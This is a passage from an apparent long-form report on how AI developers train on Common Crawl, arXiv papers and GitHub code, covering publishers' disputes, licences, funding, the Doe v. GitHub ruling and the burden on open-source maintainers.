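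The statement Common Crawl's lawyer made to the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, is harder to defend. PPC Land (2026) reports that in December 2024 the lawyer said Common Crawl had removed "approximately 50%" of the content in question. Eleven months later, Skrenta wrote that Common Crawl cannot edit its files after publication. The lawyer may have meant removal from the search index, but a rightsholder is unlikely to have understood it that way.

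### Why a page is hard to delete

A WARC file stores thousands of saved pages one after another. A separate index records where each page starts and how long it is, so software can fetch one page without reading the whole file. If Common Crawl cut a page out of the middle, every later page would move and the index would point to the wrong places. Common Crawl would have to rewrite the file and the index, then repeat the work for every crawl in which the publisher appears. Researchers who cite a particular crawl could also no longer download the same data.

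These problems make deletion slow and expensive, but not impossible. Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time. But deletion would now achieve less than publishers might hope, because developers have already copied the old crawls into C4, FineWeb and their own collections. Mozilla found that the makers of the most popular filtered versions don't update them after release. Deletion also wouldn't change models that labs have already trained.

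Common Crawl's other response is an opt-out registry, launched in September 2025. Common Crawl (2025) said it would publish the full list from every legal request it had received, because many users of the archive didn't know about the requests. The list includes the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and News Corp, along with more than 900 news sites in a single entry from a trade body. Developers can use it to remove those sites from a training set, but nothing requires them to.

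### The letters of 2026

That trade body is the News/Media Alliance, which represents American newspapers and magazines. On 29 April 2026 it wrote to Skrenta on behalf of publishers including CNN, NBC and USA Today. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) puts the number of these publishers at 20. Some Alliance members said they had asked more than two and a half years earlier for their content to be removed, without result.

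The Alliance wants Common Crawl to delete a publisher's content on request and to ban AI uses of the archive in its terms of use. Developers would then see from the registry that training on a listed site breaks those terms. The current terms instead require anyone who uses the archive for AI to cover Common Crawl's losses if a copyright claim follows. The Alliance reads this clause as a tacit admission that such uses are unlawful. The clause shows only that Common Crawl saw a risk of being sued and sensibly guarded against it while courts are still deciding the question.

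A ban would also be hard to enforce. Foppiano (2026), a Common Crawl engineer, explains that users download a crawl by taking a published list of files and adding a web address to the start of each line. Common Crawl would often have no way of knowing who had downloaded the files or why.

News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* also charges that Common Crawl is straying from its original purpose, which it describes as serving researchers, academics and historians. The history doesn't quite support this, because Elbaz wanted companies to use the archive from the beginning. He wanted them to be small companies, however, so the Alliance has a stronger case when it says that some of the largest firms in the industry now benefit.

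In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, went further by sending a cease-and-desist letter. Its members include the Associated Press, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the letter accuses Common Crawl of "flagrantly" infringing copyright and raises the possibility of a fraud claim over what it told publishers. The lawyers also reject the idea of a registry, because copyright law requires the copier to ask first. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. He told a Common Crawl forum that the foundation was helping to develop standards for site owners to state how others may use their content.

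Digital Content Next's argument doesn't depend on whether training is fair use, because Common Crawl gives complete copies of articles to anyone who wants them, and that needs a separate defence from training a model. Baack reports that Common Crawl tries to stay within fair use by sampling sites and leaving out most images. That helps little with news articles, since the text is what publishers sell. But Common Crawl also charges nothing and can point to many research uses, which courts tend to count in a copier's favour, so nobody can be confident how a judge would decide.

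No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl as of early November 2026, though publishers have sued companies with more money. In late June, a large group of them sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* (Bryant, 2026). *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports two more suits, one by Canadian publishers against Anthropic and one by American newspapers against Brave Software, which makes a web browser and search engine.

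The Brave case comes closest to Common Crawl's situation. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and several regional papers accuse Brave of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data. If they win, publishers will have a precedent against a company that supplies the labs but doesn't train their models, though Common Crawl would answer that it sells nothing.

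### Who pays for the archive

For more than fifteen years, Elbaz's family foundation paid almost all of Common Crawl's costs. The table combines figures from Common Crawl's tax filings, as reported by the grants database Grantable, with the Elbaz gifts listed in Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Elbaz foundation's gift | Gift as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
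| 2022 | $451,447 | $170,140 | $450,000 | 99.7% |
| 2023 | $1,297,813 | $600,149 | $500,000 | 38.5% |
| 2024 | $1,467,641 | $1,326,638 | $500,000 | 34.1% |

Elbaz kept donating, but his share fell because other donors arrived, and AI companies were prominent among them. Common Crawl's *Form 990-PF* for 2023 lists $250,000 each from OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Together, the two labs gave 39% of the year's donations, as much as Elbaz did. By 2024 Common Crawl was paying Skrenta $179,211 and its chief technology officer $173,283. A year earlier it had reported no employee earning more than $50,000.

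The $500,000 from OpenAI and Anthropic equalled 83% of what Common Crawl spent in 2023, based on its filing for that year, yet Skrenta describes the AI companies' gifts as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* notes that he also told Reisner the archive costs "millions of dollars" to run. Amazon hosts the files, so Skrenta may have been counting storage costs that don't appear in Common Crawl's accounts.

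The News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) states that over 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from donors "directly or closely affiliated with" leading AI companies or data brokers. At least 8 of the 13 donors were in this group. The classification is the Alliance's own and may be broad. Elbaz founded a company that sold data, and if the Alliance counted his foundation as tied to a broker, his gift alone would make up more than half of the 60%. If it didn't, nearly all the other donors' money came from AI companies, brokers and people close to them.

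The letter adds that more than half of "those donations" came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation, a charity linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. On either reading, these three gave at least 30% of the total.

Skrenta says that no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes, and this can't be disproved from the accounts. The order of events supports him to some extent, because Common Crawl was giving its files to everyone, with little filtering, long before the labs gave it anything. But it now has a conflict of interest, even if nobody has ever asked for a favour. It has to decide whether to ban AI training, and a ban would offend donors who supply a large part of its budget.

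### The same files for everyone

Universities and OpenAI download the same Common Crawl files, and use by one doesn't reduce what is available to the other. Mozilla credits Common Crawl with making research on language models more open and with allowing researchers and smaller companies to build their own models. These users also depend on it more than large labs do. Google had crawled the web for years before Common Crawl existed, and other large labs can afford their own crawlers. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a researcher who needs a billion pages before starting a study would otherwise have to build a crawler.

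The publishers' proposed ban would therefore do the most harm to the people Elbaz meant to help. It would cover a university's translation research as well as a commercial chatbot. The biggest labs could keep the copies they have and continue crawling for themselves.

Baack writes that generative AI in its current form would probably not exist without Common Crawl. That may be too strong, since a well-funded lab could have crawled the web itself, though this would have been slower and much more expensive. In 2020, when OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from the archive, Common Crawl reported spending $119,076 on its charitable work. OpenAI was then a newcomer trying to compete with Google, much like the companies Elbaz had wanted to help. The archive helped it compete, and OpenAI has since become a giant itself.

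The people who wrote the pages gained the least. Skrenta told Reisner that publishers who opt out are excluding themselves from "Search 2.0", his term for AI products that people use to find information. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes him as saying, more bluntly, "You shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there. He also said that The Atlantic was not a crucial part of the internet, because other sites publish the same things.

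Pixel Envy replies that this is true of any one site but not of all of them together. AI tools would be noticeably worse if every major publisher managed to withdraw, but a single publisher that opts out changes almost nothing, which is why the trade bodies wrote on behalf of hundreds of sites. The archive also holds pages by bloggers and hobbyists, most of whom have no trade body and may not know their pages are there.

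## How arXiv papers became training text

Researchers choose a licence for every paper they post on arXiv so, unlike most people whose pages are in Common Crawl, they have stated what others may do with their work. Most chose a licence that lets arXiv distribute the paper and grants no permissions to anyone else. Developers have trained models on arXiv papers anyway, and by autumn 2026 AI models were proving theorems that the researchers who write such papers had been unable to prove.

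### What authors agree to

Most authors have used arXiv's own licence, which lets arXiv distribute the paper forever but leaves the copyright with the author and grants no reuse rights to third parties. On its *Reuse Requests* page, arXiv tells anyone who wants to repost such a paper to ask the author. The *Submission Agreement* also lets authors choose one of four Creative Commons licences or dedicate the paper to the public domain. Authors can't change their choice afterwards.

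Wang and Zhang, in *Governing Knowledge Reuse through Research Infrastructure*, counted the licences on papers submitted in 2019.

| Licence | What it lets others do | Share of 2019 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's own licence | No reuse beyond what copyright law already allows | 92.1% |
| CC BY | Reuse for any purpose, naming the author | 3.4% |
| CC BY-NC-SA | Non-commercial reuse, naming the author, with adaptations under the same terms | 2.1% |
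| CC0 (public domain) | Anything | 0.9% |
| CC BY-SA | Reuse for any purpose, naming the author, with adaptations under the same terms | 0.7% |

On 9 November 2020 arXiv reordered its licence menu, moving CC BY to the top and its own licence from first place to last. It also added a Creative Commons licence that forbids both commercial use and adaptation. Wang and Zhang compared papers posted in the 90 days before and after the change, leaving out those later revised because a revision could have changed the recorded licence. The share under CC BY or CC BY-SA rose by 27.8 percentage points, from 5.8% to about a third. The increase was immediate and came seven weeks before new open-access rules from a group of mainly European research funders took effect, so those rules probably didn't cause it.

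Many authors had evidently been choosing whichever licence was listed first, so neither the old choices nor the new ones are strong evidence of what authors want done with their papers. Wang and Zhang also found no sign that the more permissive licences brought authors more citations.

Older papers mostly remain under the old terms. Of 654,395 revised papers whose versions all predate the change, only 1.86% carry CC BY or CC BY-SA, and arXiv still describes papers under its own licence as the "overwhelming majority". A developer who trains on those papers has to rely on fair use or a text-mining exception. The licence is a bigger obstacle for developers who want to publish their training data than for labs that keep it secret, because publishing the data means distributing the papers themselves.

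### Downloading the whole archive

arXiv offers its papers in bulk through Amazon's cloud storage, and the person downloading them pays Amazon for the transfer. This spares arXiv some of the costs that crawlers impose on Wikipedia, but none of the payment reaches arXiv.

Software can also fetch papers through arXiv's API. Its terms allow one request every three seconds and let users store papers for personal use or research. Users may not serve copies from their own machines unless the author or the paper's licence permits it. It isn't obvious whether a company's training of a commercial model counts as research under these terms.

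The API can still be overloaded. In *Rate limit issue* (2026), Maltzan, who works for arXiv, told users that new traffic had made the API respond slowly and refuse some legitimate requests for several days around the start of June 2026, until staff limited that traffic. Maltzan didn't say who was behind it.

### Why the source files matter

arXiv grew out of an email list that the string theorist Joanne Cohn started in 1989 to circulate manuscripts typed in TeX, a typesetting language, according to Physics Today (2026). Most mathematicians and physicists now write in LaTeX, which is built on TeX, and arXiv asks them to submit the source file and not just a finished PDF.

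Their LaTeX source made arXiv papers unusually good training material. In LaTeX, an author types x squared as `x^2` and a fraction as `\frac{a}{b+1}`, so the characters record the structure of the formula. A PDF mostly records where to draw each symbol. Software that extracts text from a PDF may turn x² into x2, or run the top and bottom of a fraction together, and a model trained on the result would learn bad mathematics. The LaTeX source also marks where each theorem and proof begins and ends.

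Source files still need cleaning, because authors define their own abbreviations for symbols they use often. LLaMA's developers replaced these with the full commands, so that the same formula would look alike in different papers, and deleted the authors' comments.

### What the papers add to a model

arXiv supplied about 9% of the Pile's mixture and 2.5% of LLaMA's. Developers of mathematical models used much more of it. In 2022 Google researchers built Minerva by giving PaLM, a general language model, further training on a mixture that was 47.5% arXiv papers and 47.5% web pages containing mathematics. The largest version solved 33.6% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, and PaLM had solved 8.8%. The improvement was large, but the experiment couldn't show whether it came from the papers or the web pages.

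Proof-Pile-2, a public collection released in 2023, held about 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers and 15 billion of mathematical web pages. The developers of Llemma, the model trained on it, tried several mixtures and chose one that drew twice as much text from the smaller set of web pages as from the papers.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek tested arXiv papers separately in its 2024 DeepSeekMath study. A small model that solved 3.0% of the problems in the MATH benchmark solved 3.4% after further training on arXiv papers, and 13.6% after training instead on mathematical web pages that DeepSeek had selected from Common Crawl. A larger model, already trained on code, fell from 12.5% to 11.1% after training on arXiv papers. The researchers concluded that the papers seemed ineffective for improving mathematical reasoning.

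DeepSeekMath lists what its arXiv experiments didn't test, including larger models and arXiv text combined with other kinds of data. The final training mixture was still 10% arXiv papers, so the researchers evidently didn't think the papers were useless.

Papers are written for experts and skip routine steps, while competition problems mostly test routine steps and short tricks. Web pages that explain a solution to a student are closer to what these problems test. Papers may be better for teaching notation and facts. Meta's Galactica, a 2022 model whose training text was 83% scientific papers, completed 68.2% of the LaTeX equations in one test, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. But Meta didn't train a matching model without the papers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

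All these experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, and competition problems are no longer a good test of the leading ones. Proving a new theorem requires knowing which methods specialists have already tried, and much of that knowledge is only in papers. arXiv may therefore be worth more to today's models than DeepSeek's test implied, though it may be worth less as training text now that models can look up papers. The frontier labs could measure this, but they don't publish comparisons of models trained with and without arXiv.

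### What mathematicians got back

AI has contributed a great deal to mathematics in 2026, whatever share of the credit belongs to arXiv. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, recount the events in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). In May, a language model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September, an AI-generated solution followed for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

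Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks and proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the original hypothesis, open for 167 years. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI might prove it together around 2050. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Members of the community that maintains Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, independently compiled the code and confirmed it.

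Anyone may now use these theorems for free, which is roughly what researchers hope for when they post a paper. But the Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and people have not yet worked out why it works. Mathematicians usually value a proof for its ideas as much as for its conclusion, so somebody has to extract the ideas, write surveys and give lectures. Brandenberger and colleagues call this work "proof digestion". Mathematicians who have university jobs, or are looking for one, will probably do much of it.

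One surveyed mathematician wanted the community to refuse AI companies' proofs until the companies wrote them up better and cited the techniques they used. The respondent suggested that the companies could hire editors to do this. That would be a fairly cheap way to give something back to the literature and restore some of the credit that developers remove when they strip names and bibliographies from training text.

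### What early-career mathematicians reported

Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students, and 69.9% of all respondents said that over the last couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to DeepTech, more than three quarters said AI had made them less motivated to do research.

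The 69.9% includes anyone whose chance of staying fell, even from 90% to 85%, so it doesn't mean that seven in ten plan to leave. The question didn't mention AI. Most people would have had AI in mind because the survey was about it, but American universities were also short of money, which may have affected the answers. Colleagues passed the form around by email and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. But nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions and before the Riemann proof, so the mood may well have been worse by December.

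In their written answers, respondents explained what they feared. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of tokens for a professor and a $40,000 postdoc. Another had lost a result to a group using AI, and had also published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had found, which helped the respondent's CV but weren't a source of pride. A few were less gloomy, and one thought universities might need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

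Many of them also pay for AI. Of the 181 people who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% covered at least part of the cost themselves, and 12% had free access from an AI lab. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, and that more than half of those who used AI for research didn't enjoy it. Some students now pay for models trained on papers their teachers posted to arXiv for free, because they are afraid of falling behind.

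The survey had no multiple-choice question about whether labs should train on researchers' papers. An article from the University of California argues that they should, because AI will be more useful to universities and society if it learns from peer-reviewed literature rather than Reddit or YouTube. It also argues that authors shouldn't put their work behind paywalls in response. This is one institution's opinion and is weak evidence of how a typical author feels.

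### The load on the moderators

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so the monthly total took eight years to double. It then doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. Boboris, who writes for arXiv, explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers. Volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people well above it. AI tools have removed that limit.

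Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. In autumn 2025, arXiv had already begun to require peer review before accepting computer science surveys and position papers, after what The Decoder describes as a flood of AI-generated ones. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains AI output they plainly hadn't checked, such as references to papers that don't exist.

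Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, accepts that the pressure is real and notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. But she objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. A researcher with good tools may now get from a question to a result in days, and the cap applies equally to that person's fifth sound paper and someone else's fifth bad one. She has a point, but arXiv had to act before it had a reliable way to tell those papers apart. The cap also affects authors who don't use AI, such as someone with three finished papers and a job application due.

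Wikipedia's extra work comes largely from bots downloading its pages, but arXiv's larger burden comes from papers people write with AI. Charging labs for downloads wouldn't reduce that burden.

### Who pays for arXiv

arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 financial year and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell University, its host at the time, helped to cover the gap and gave a further $819,000 in kind, and more than 270 organisations contributed, according to Science (2026). Cornell could no longer afford to make up the deficits, and some donors abroad were reluctant to send money to an American university. arXiv became an independent non-profit on 1 July 2026.

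That September, Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment over three to five years. That is $3.4 million to $5.7 million a year, or at least half of what arXiv spent in 2025. All three donors' money comes from quantitative trading, which employs many mathematicians and physicists. An adviser at the Simons Foundation told Physics Today in May that arXiv had raised enough for its first three years of independence. That estimate may prove optimistic, because monthly submissions have risen by about a third since the spring.

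AI companies contribute to arXiv, but not prominently. In April 2026, arXiv's *Our Supporters* page listed Google as a gold sponsor and Microsoft Research as a silver sponsor. OpenAI and Anthropic, both donors to Common Crawl, were not listed. infoDOCKET (2025) reports a further $7 million from NASA and Schmidt Sciences, one of Eric Schmidt's charities, partly to finish modernising arXiv's software.

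arXiv doesn't sell its content, and has no equivalent of Wikimedia Enterprise. Its *Funding Support* page instead encourages companies that benefit from the archive to give between $10,000 and $200,000, or to help in kind. If five labs each gave the maximum every year, they would cover about 15% of what arXiv spent in 2025.

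## How open code became a commercial coding product

Programmers who publish code under an open licence usually know that companies may profit from it, but few can have expected the company that hosts their code to sell a product trained on it. GitHub, the largest host, sells such a product. It has belonged to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, since 2018. The Wikimedia Foundation can ask AI companies for money, but GitHub would have to ask its own parent company.

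### From Codex to coding agents

OpenAI introduced Codex, a model for writing code, in July 2021. Its researchers had copied 54 million public repositories from GitHub, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes of Python, and trained GPT models further on the result. They then tested the models on 164 short programming problems by running each answer. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Models trained on the same code without GPT's earlier training on ordinary text did about as well, so the skill came mostly from the repositories.

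GitHub released a preview of Copilot, built on Codex, that summer and began charging $10 a month for it a year later. The first version suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. By October 2026, Copilot's agents could work through a task in the cloud or on the user's machine, operate desktop applications and take instructions sent from a phone, as GitHub (2026) announced.

### What Microsoft gets from GitHub's users

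Microsoft has firmer permission than its rivals to use public code on GitHub, though any lab can download it. GitHub's terms of service, in force since April 2026, let GitHub and its affiliates, explicitly including Microsoft, train AI models on the code that users post. Users receive no payment, and they waive their right to credit as far as GitHub and Microsoft need this to use the code. The permission ends if a user deletes the code, unless another user has already copied the repository.

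An uploader can't give away rights that belong to someone else. GitHub hosts a copy of the Linux kernel, for example, but many of the kernel's contributors send in their work by email and may never have agreed to GitHub's terms. Microsoft, like any other lab, has to rely on the open licence or fair use for their code.

Under one clause, a company that collects public content from GitHub to train a commercial model must let GitHub collect the company's own public data for the same purpose. The clause applies only to companies whose products have at least 700 million monthly users, such as Google and Meta. GitHub could therefore get data in exchange for its users' code without the users getting anything.

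GitHub's rivals can't download its data on how people use Copilot. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used this data from individual accounts for training unless the user opts out. GitHub says the data includes prompts, file names, the code around the cursor and the suggestions that users accept or change. It says it made the change because training on data from Microsoft employees had improved its models, and programmers accepted more of their suggestions in several languages. GitHub had previously promised not to train on data from any plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026).

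GitHub says in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it doesn't train on private repositories merely stored on its servers. But when someone with an individual account uses Copilot on private code, GitHub may train on the parts that Copilot reads. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, and they can also set Copilot to ignore particular files, as GitHub describes in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). heise's *GitHub will train Copilot models with user data in the future* reports that students and teachers on free Pro plans are exempt too. A volunteer with an ordinary free account has to opt out in the settings.

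### What code licences ask of a model

The MIT licence requires attribution in every copy of the program and in any "substantial portions" of it. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, requires anyone who distributes a program based on GPL code to supply that program's source code. Both licences' conditions apply to copies and adaptations, so anyone who thinks the attribution or share-alike conditions apply to a model has to show that the model is a copy or an adaptation.

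Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which suggests that their parameters hold some of it in some form. But the parameters mostly record patterns across billions of lines, and nobody can extract more than a small part of the originals. Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image generator's parameters were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Neither case involved code, but a programmer who wants copyleft to apply to a model needs an argument similar to the Munich court's.

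The GPL requires people to share source code when they distribute a program. A company that runs a model on its own servers distributes nothing, so it might not have to share its code. The AGPL, a stricter licence, closes this gap for software that people use over a network, but it covers much less code.

On a narrower view, GitHub owes programmers something only when Copilot's output copies their code. GitHub's own research found that around 1% of Copilot suggestions matched existing code for more than about 150 characters, and some of those matches were boilerplate that anyone might write. GitHub has since added a filter that blocks matching suggestions, and a feature that shows users where the matching code came from and under which licence. Attribution is therefore technically possible for copied passages, but no one can identify whose work the other 99% of suggestions may draw on.

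Copyleft is also weak because copyright protects code but not the idea behind it. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains a Python package called chardet, used Claude to rewrite it from scratch and changed its licence from copyleft to MIT. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. Blanchard answered that a similarity checker had found less than 2% overlap with earlier versions. But the rewrite was hardly independent, since Blanchard had worked on the old code for years and Claude had very probably seen it in training.

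A developer writing on jmmv.dev (2026) asks whether projects should adopt the AGPL now that AI can closely imitate a program's design with almost no effort. The AGPL would help against companies that copy the code, but not much against a competent imitation, because it is still a copyright licence.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. They mainly claimed that the companies had violated section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing an author's name, copyright notice or licence terms from a work. The DMCA allows at least $2,500 in damages per violation, so the total across Copilot's users would be large. The programmers didn't allege ordinary copyright infringement, so fair use was never the central question.

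Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The DMCA claim lasted another year. *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, explains that Tigar required the output to be identical to the plaintiffs' code and found that they had not plausibly alleged this. In September 2024, he let the plaintiffs appeal on this point before the rest of the case was finished, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

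The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) accepted that they faced a real enough risk of harm to bring the claim, but reasoned that Copilot doesn't remove copyright notices because it generates new code that never carried one. The test is therefore whether somebody removed a notice from an existing copy, and similar output without a notice doesn't prove that. Such output can still count as circumstantial evidence, according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that had supported the defendants.

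The programmers also made an argument about what the companies did to the code in training. The court refused to consider it because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier, a point that Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* treats as central to the ruling. Another plaintiff might have more success with it. Meta's developers stripped the headers from code files when they built LLaMA's training set, which is much closer to removing a notice than anything Copilot does when it writes a function.

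Opinions on the ruling don't divide neatly between programmers and companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the DMCA creates no general right to attribution. Writing for the group in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers. STM, an association of academic publishers, had sided with the programmers, arguing that requiring copies to be identical conflicts with the statute and international treaties, and that text is especially easy to alter slightly.

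Two breach-of-contract claims survive. They may matter more for the commons than the DMCA claim did, because they concern whether a lab that trains on licensed code has to follow the licence. The companies can argue that fair use made the licence unnecessary, but no court has decided whether it does for code.

### A more cautious design

In 2022 Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode, a project to build code models in the open. Its first dataset, The Stack, held about 3 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages. The developers kept only files under licences they classed as permissive. These at first included three weak copyleft licences, but the developers removed that code in the next version. They published the dataset with a tool that let programmers check whether it included their repositories and ask for removal. They also offered a search tool to check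 whether a model's output matched the training data, since permissive licences still require attribution.

The second version, released in 2024, drew on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria launched to preserve the world's source code. Software Heritage had published conditions for training models on its archive: developers must release the models under an open licence and identify the code they trained on, and authors should, where possible, be able to withdraw their code before training starts.

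Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to opt out. It removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, at a time when GitHub had more than 100 million users. The small number of opt-outs is weak evidence of what contributors want, because most programmers had probably never heard of BigCode, and requests come only from people who know they can opt out and care enough to do so.

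BigCode was also less strict with its second dataset, which included files with no licence at all. The author of such a file has granted no permission to reuse it, so BigCode relied partly on the same legal arguments as OpenAI, although it disclosed what it had used.

No frontier lab is known to have adopted the whole design. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't list the repositories OpenAI used, so programmers can't check whether theirs were included. GitHub's opt-out covers people's use of Copilot, not their public code. Software Heritage's first condition would be the hardest for a commercial lab to accept, because the lab would have to give its model away.

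### What maintainers gained

Maintainers, who review changes and keep a project working, are often heavy users of the tools trained on their code. GitHub has given maintainers of popular projects free access to Copilot since 2022. In February 2026, Anthropic offered maintainers of large projects six free months of its $200-a-month Claude plan. These gifts are useful, but the companies choose who qualifies and when the offer ends. The author of a small package that thousands of programs depend on may not have enough GitHub stars to qualify.

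The value of the tools themselves is harder to measure. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%. The 26% figure is the better guide because it comes from thousands of employees doing their normal jobs, while the 56% figure comes from a single exercise in which programmers wrote a small web server. The paper also cites a study of 170,000 programmers on GitHub, which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Adopting AI was associated with only 3.6% more code contributions per quarter, so programmers evidently spent much of the time they saved on other things.

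Experienced maintainers may have gained least from the early tools. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. The new data suggested a speed-up but were too skewed to give a reliable figure. All of these studies predate the agents of late 2026, which can do far more, so they probably understate the gain today.

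### More reports and fewer visitors

The same tools also let strangers create more work for maintainers. Saffron (2025), who helps develop the open-source forum program Discourse, accepts that the tools are useful but observes in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that AI has made code easy to write but not to review. An agent can propose hundreds of lines in minutes, and a maintainer then has to work out whether they are correct. arXiv's moderators face much the same problem with papers.

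The best-documented case of AI-generated reports burdening an open-source project is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that about 20% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were AI-generated slop, and volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that didn't exist. The project paid for genuine findings, which gave people a reason to submit doubtful reports in the hope of being paid. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, by Geerling, quotes a complaint from the project that such reporters insist on their findings but rarely help to write a fix. Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, has also seen an increase in AI slop.

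AI has also helped curl. In September 2025 a researcher used AI tools to find a long list of real defects, and Stenberg's team fixed dozens of them. The researcher knew how to check the results and did so before sending them. As models improve, more reports will be correct, which is better for curl's users but doesn't reduce the number volunteers have to read.

Some maintainers have also lost income. Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages, and its makers fund it by selling ready-made components that programmers discover through the documentation. Koren and colleagues quote its creator, Adam Wathan, who reported in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Downloads meanwhile kept rising. Wathan laid off three of his four engineers, and several companies, including Google, then offered sponsorship.

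Lost visits may not explain the whole fall in revenue. AI can also write the kind of component Tailwind sells, so some customers who still read the documentation may no longer need to buy anything. AI may have caused both problems, but sending readers back to the documentation would solve only the first.

### Could AI shrink open source?

Koren and colleagues, who are economists, built a mathematical model of what would happen if Tailwind's experience became common. Vibe coding, in their use of the term, means letting an AI agent choose and combine open-source packages while the user rarely reads the documentation or reports a bug. The authors assume that developers pay to build a package before they know how good it will be. They publish it if the reward from its users covers the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward can be money, reputation or a better job, but it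 comes only from people who use the package directly:

reward per user = original reward × (1 − share of users who go through AI).

AI also makes new software cheaper to build, because developers can use existing packages more easily. The question is which effect is larger. Suppose 70% of users go through AI. With the paper's preferred values, development costs fall by about 12%, while the reward falls by 70%. The number of published packages follows from

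packages published = reward per user ÷ (cost of publishing one × a constant),

so it also falls by 70%. Users gain from better tools but lose more from having fewer packages to choose from. Putting the same values into the paper's welfare formula leaves them about 36% worse off.

For as many developers to start projects as before, the reward could fall by no more than 11%. Either maintainers would need to get 84% of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants, or each AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user.

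If only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects, however, quality rises and the number of packages stays the same. Koren and colleagues regard this as the short-run case, so early benefits from AI wouldn't contradict their prediction.

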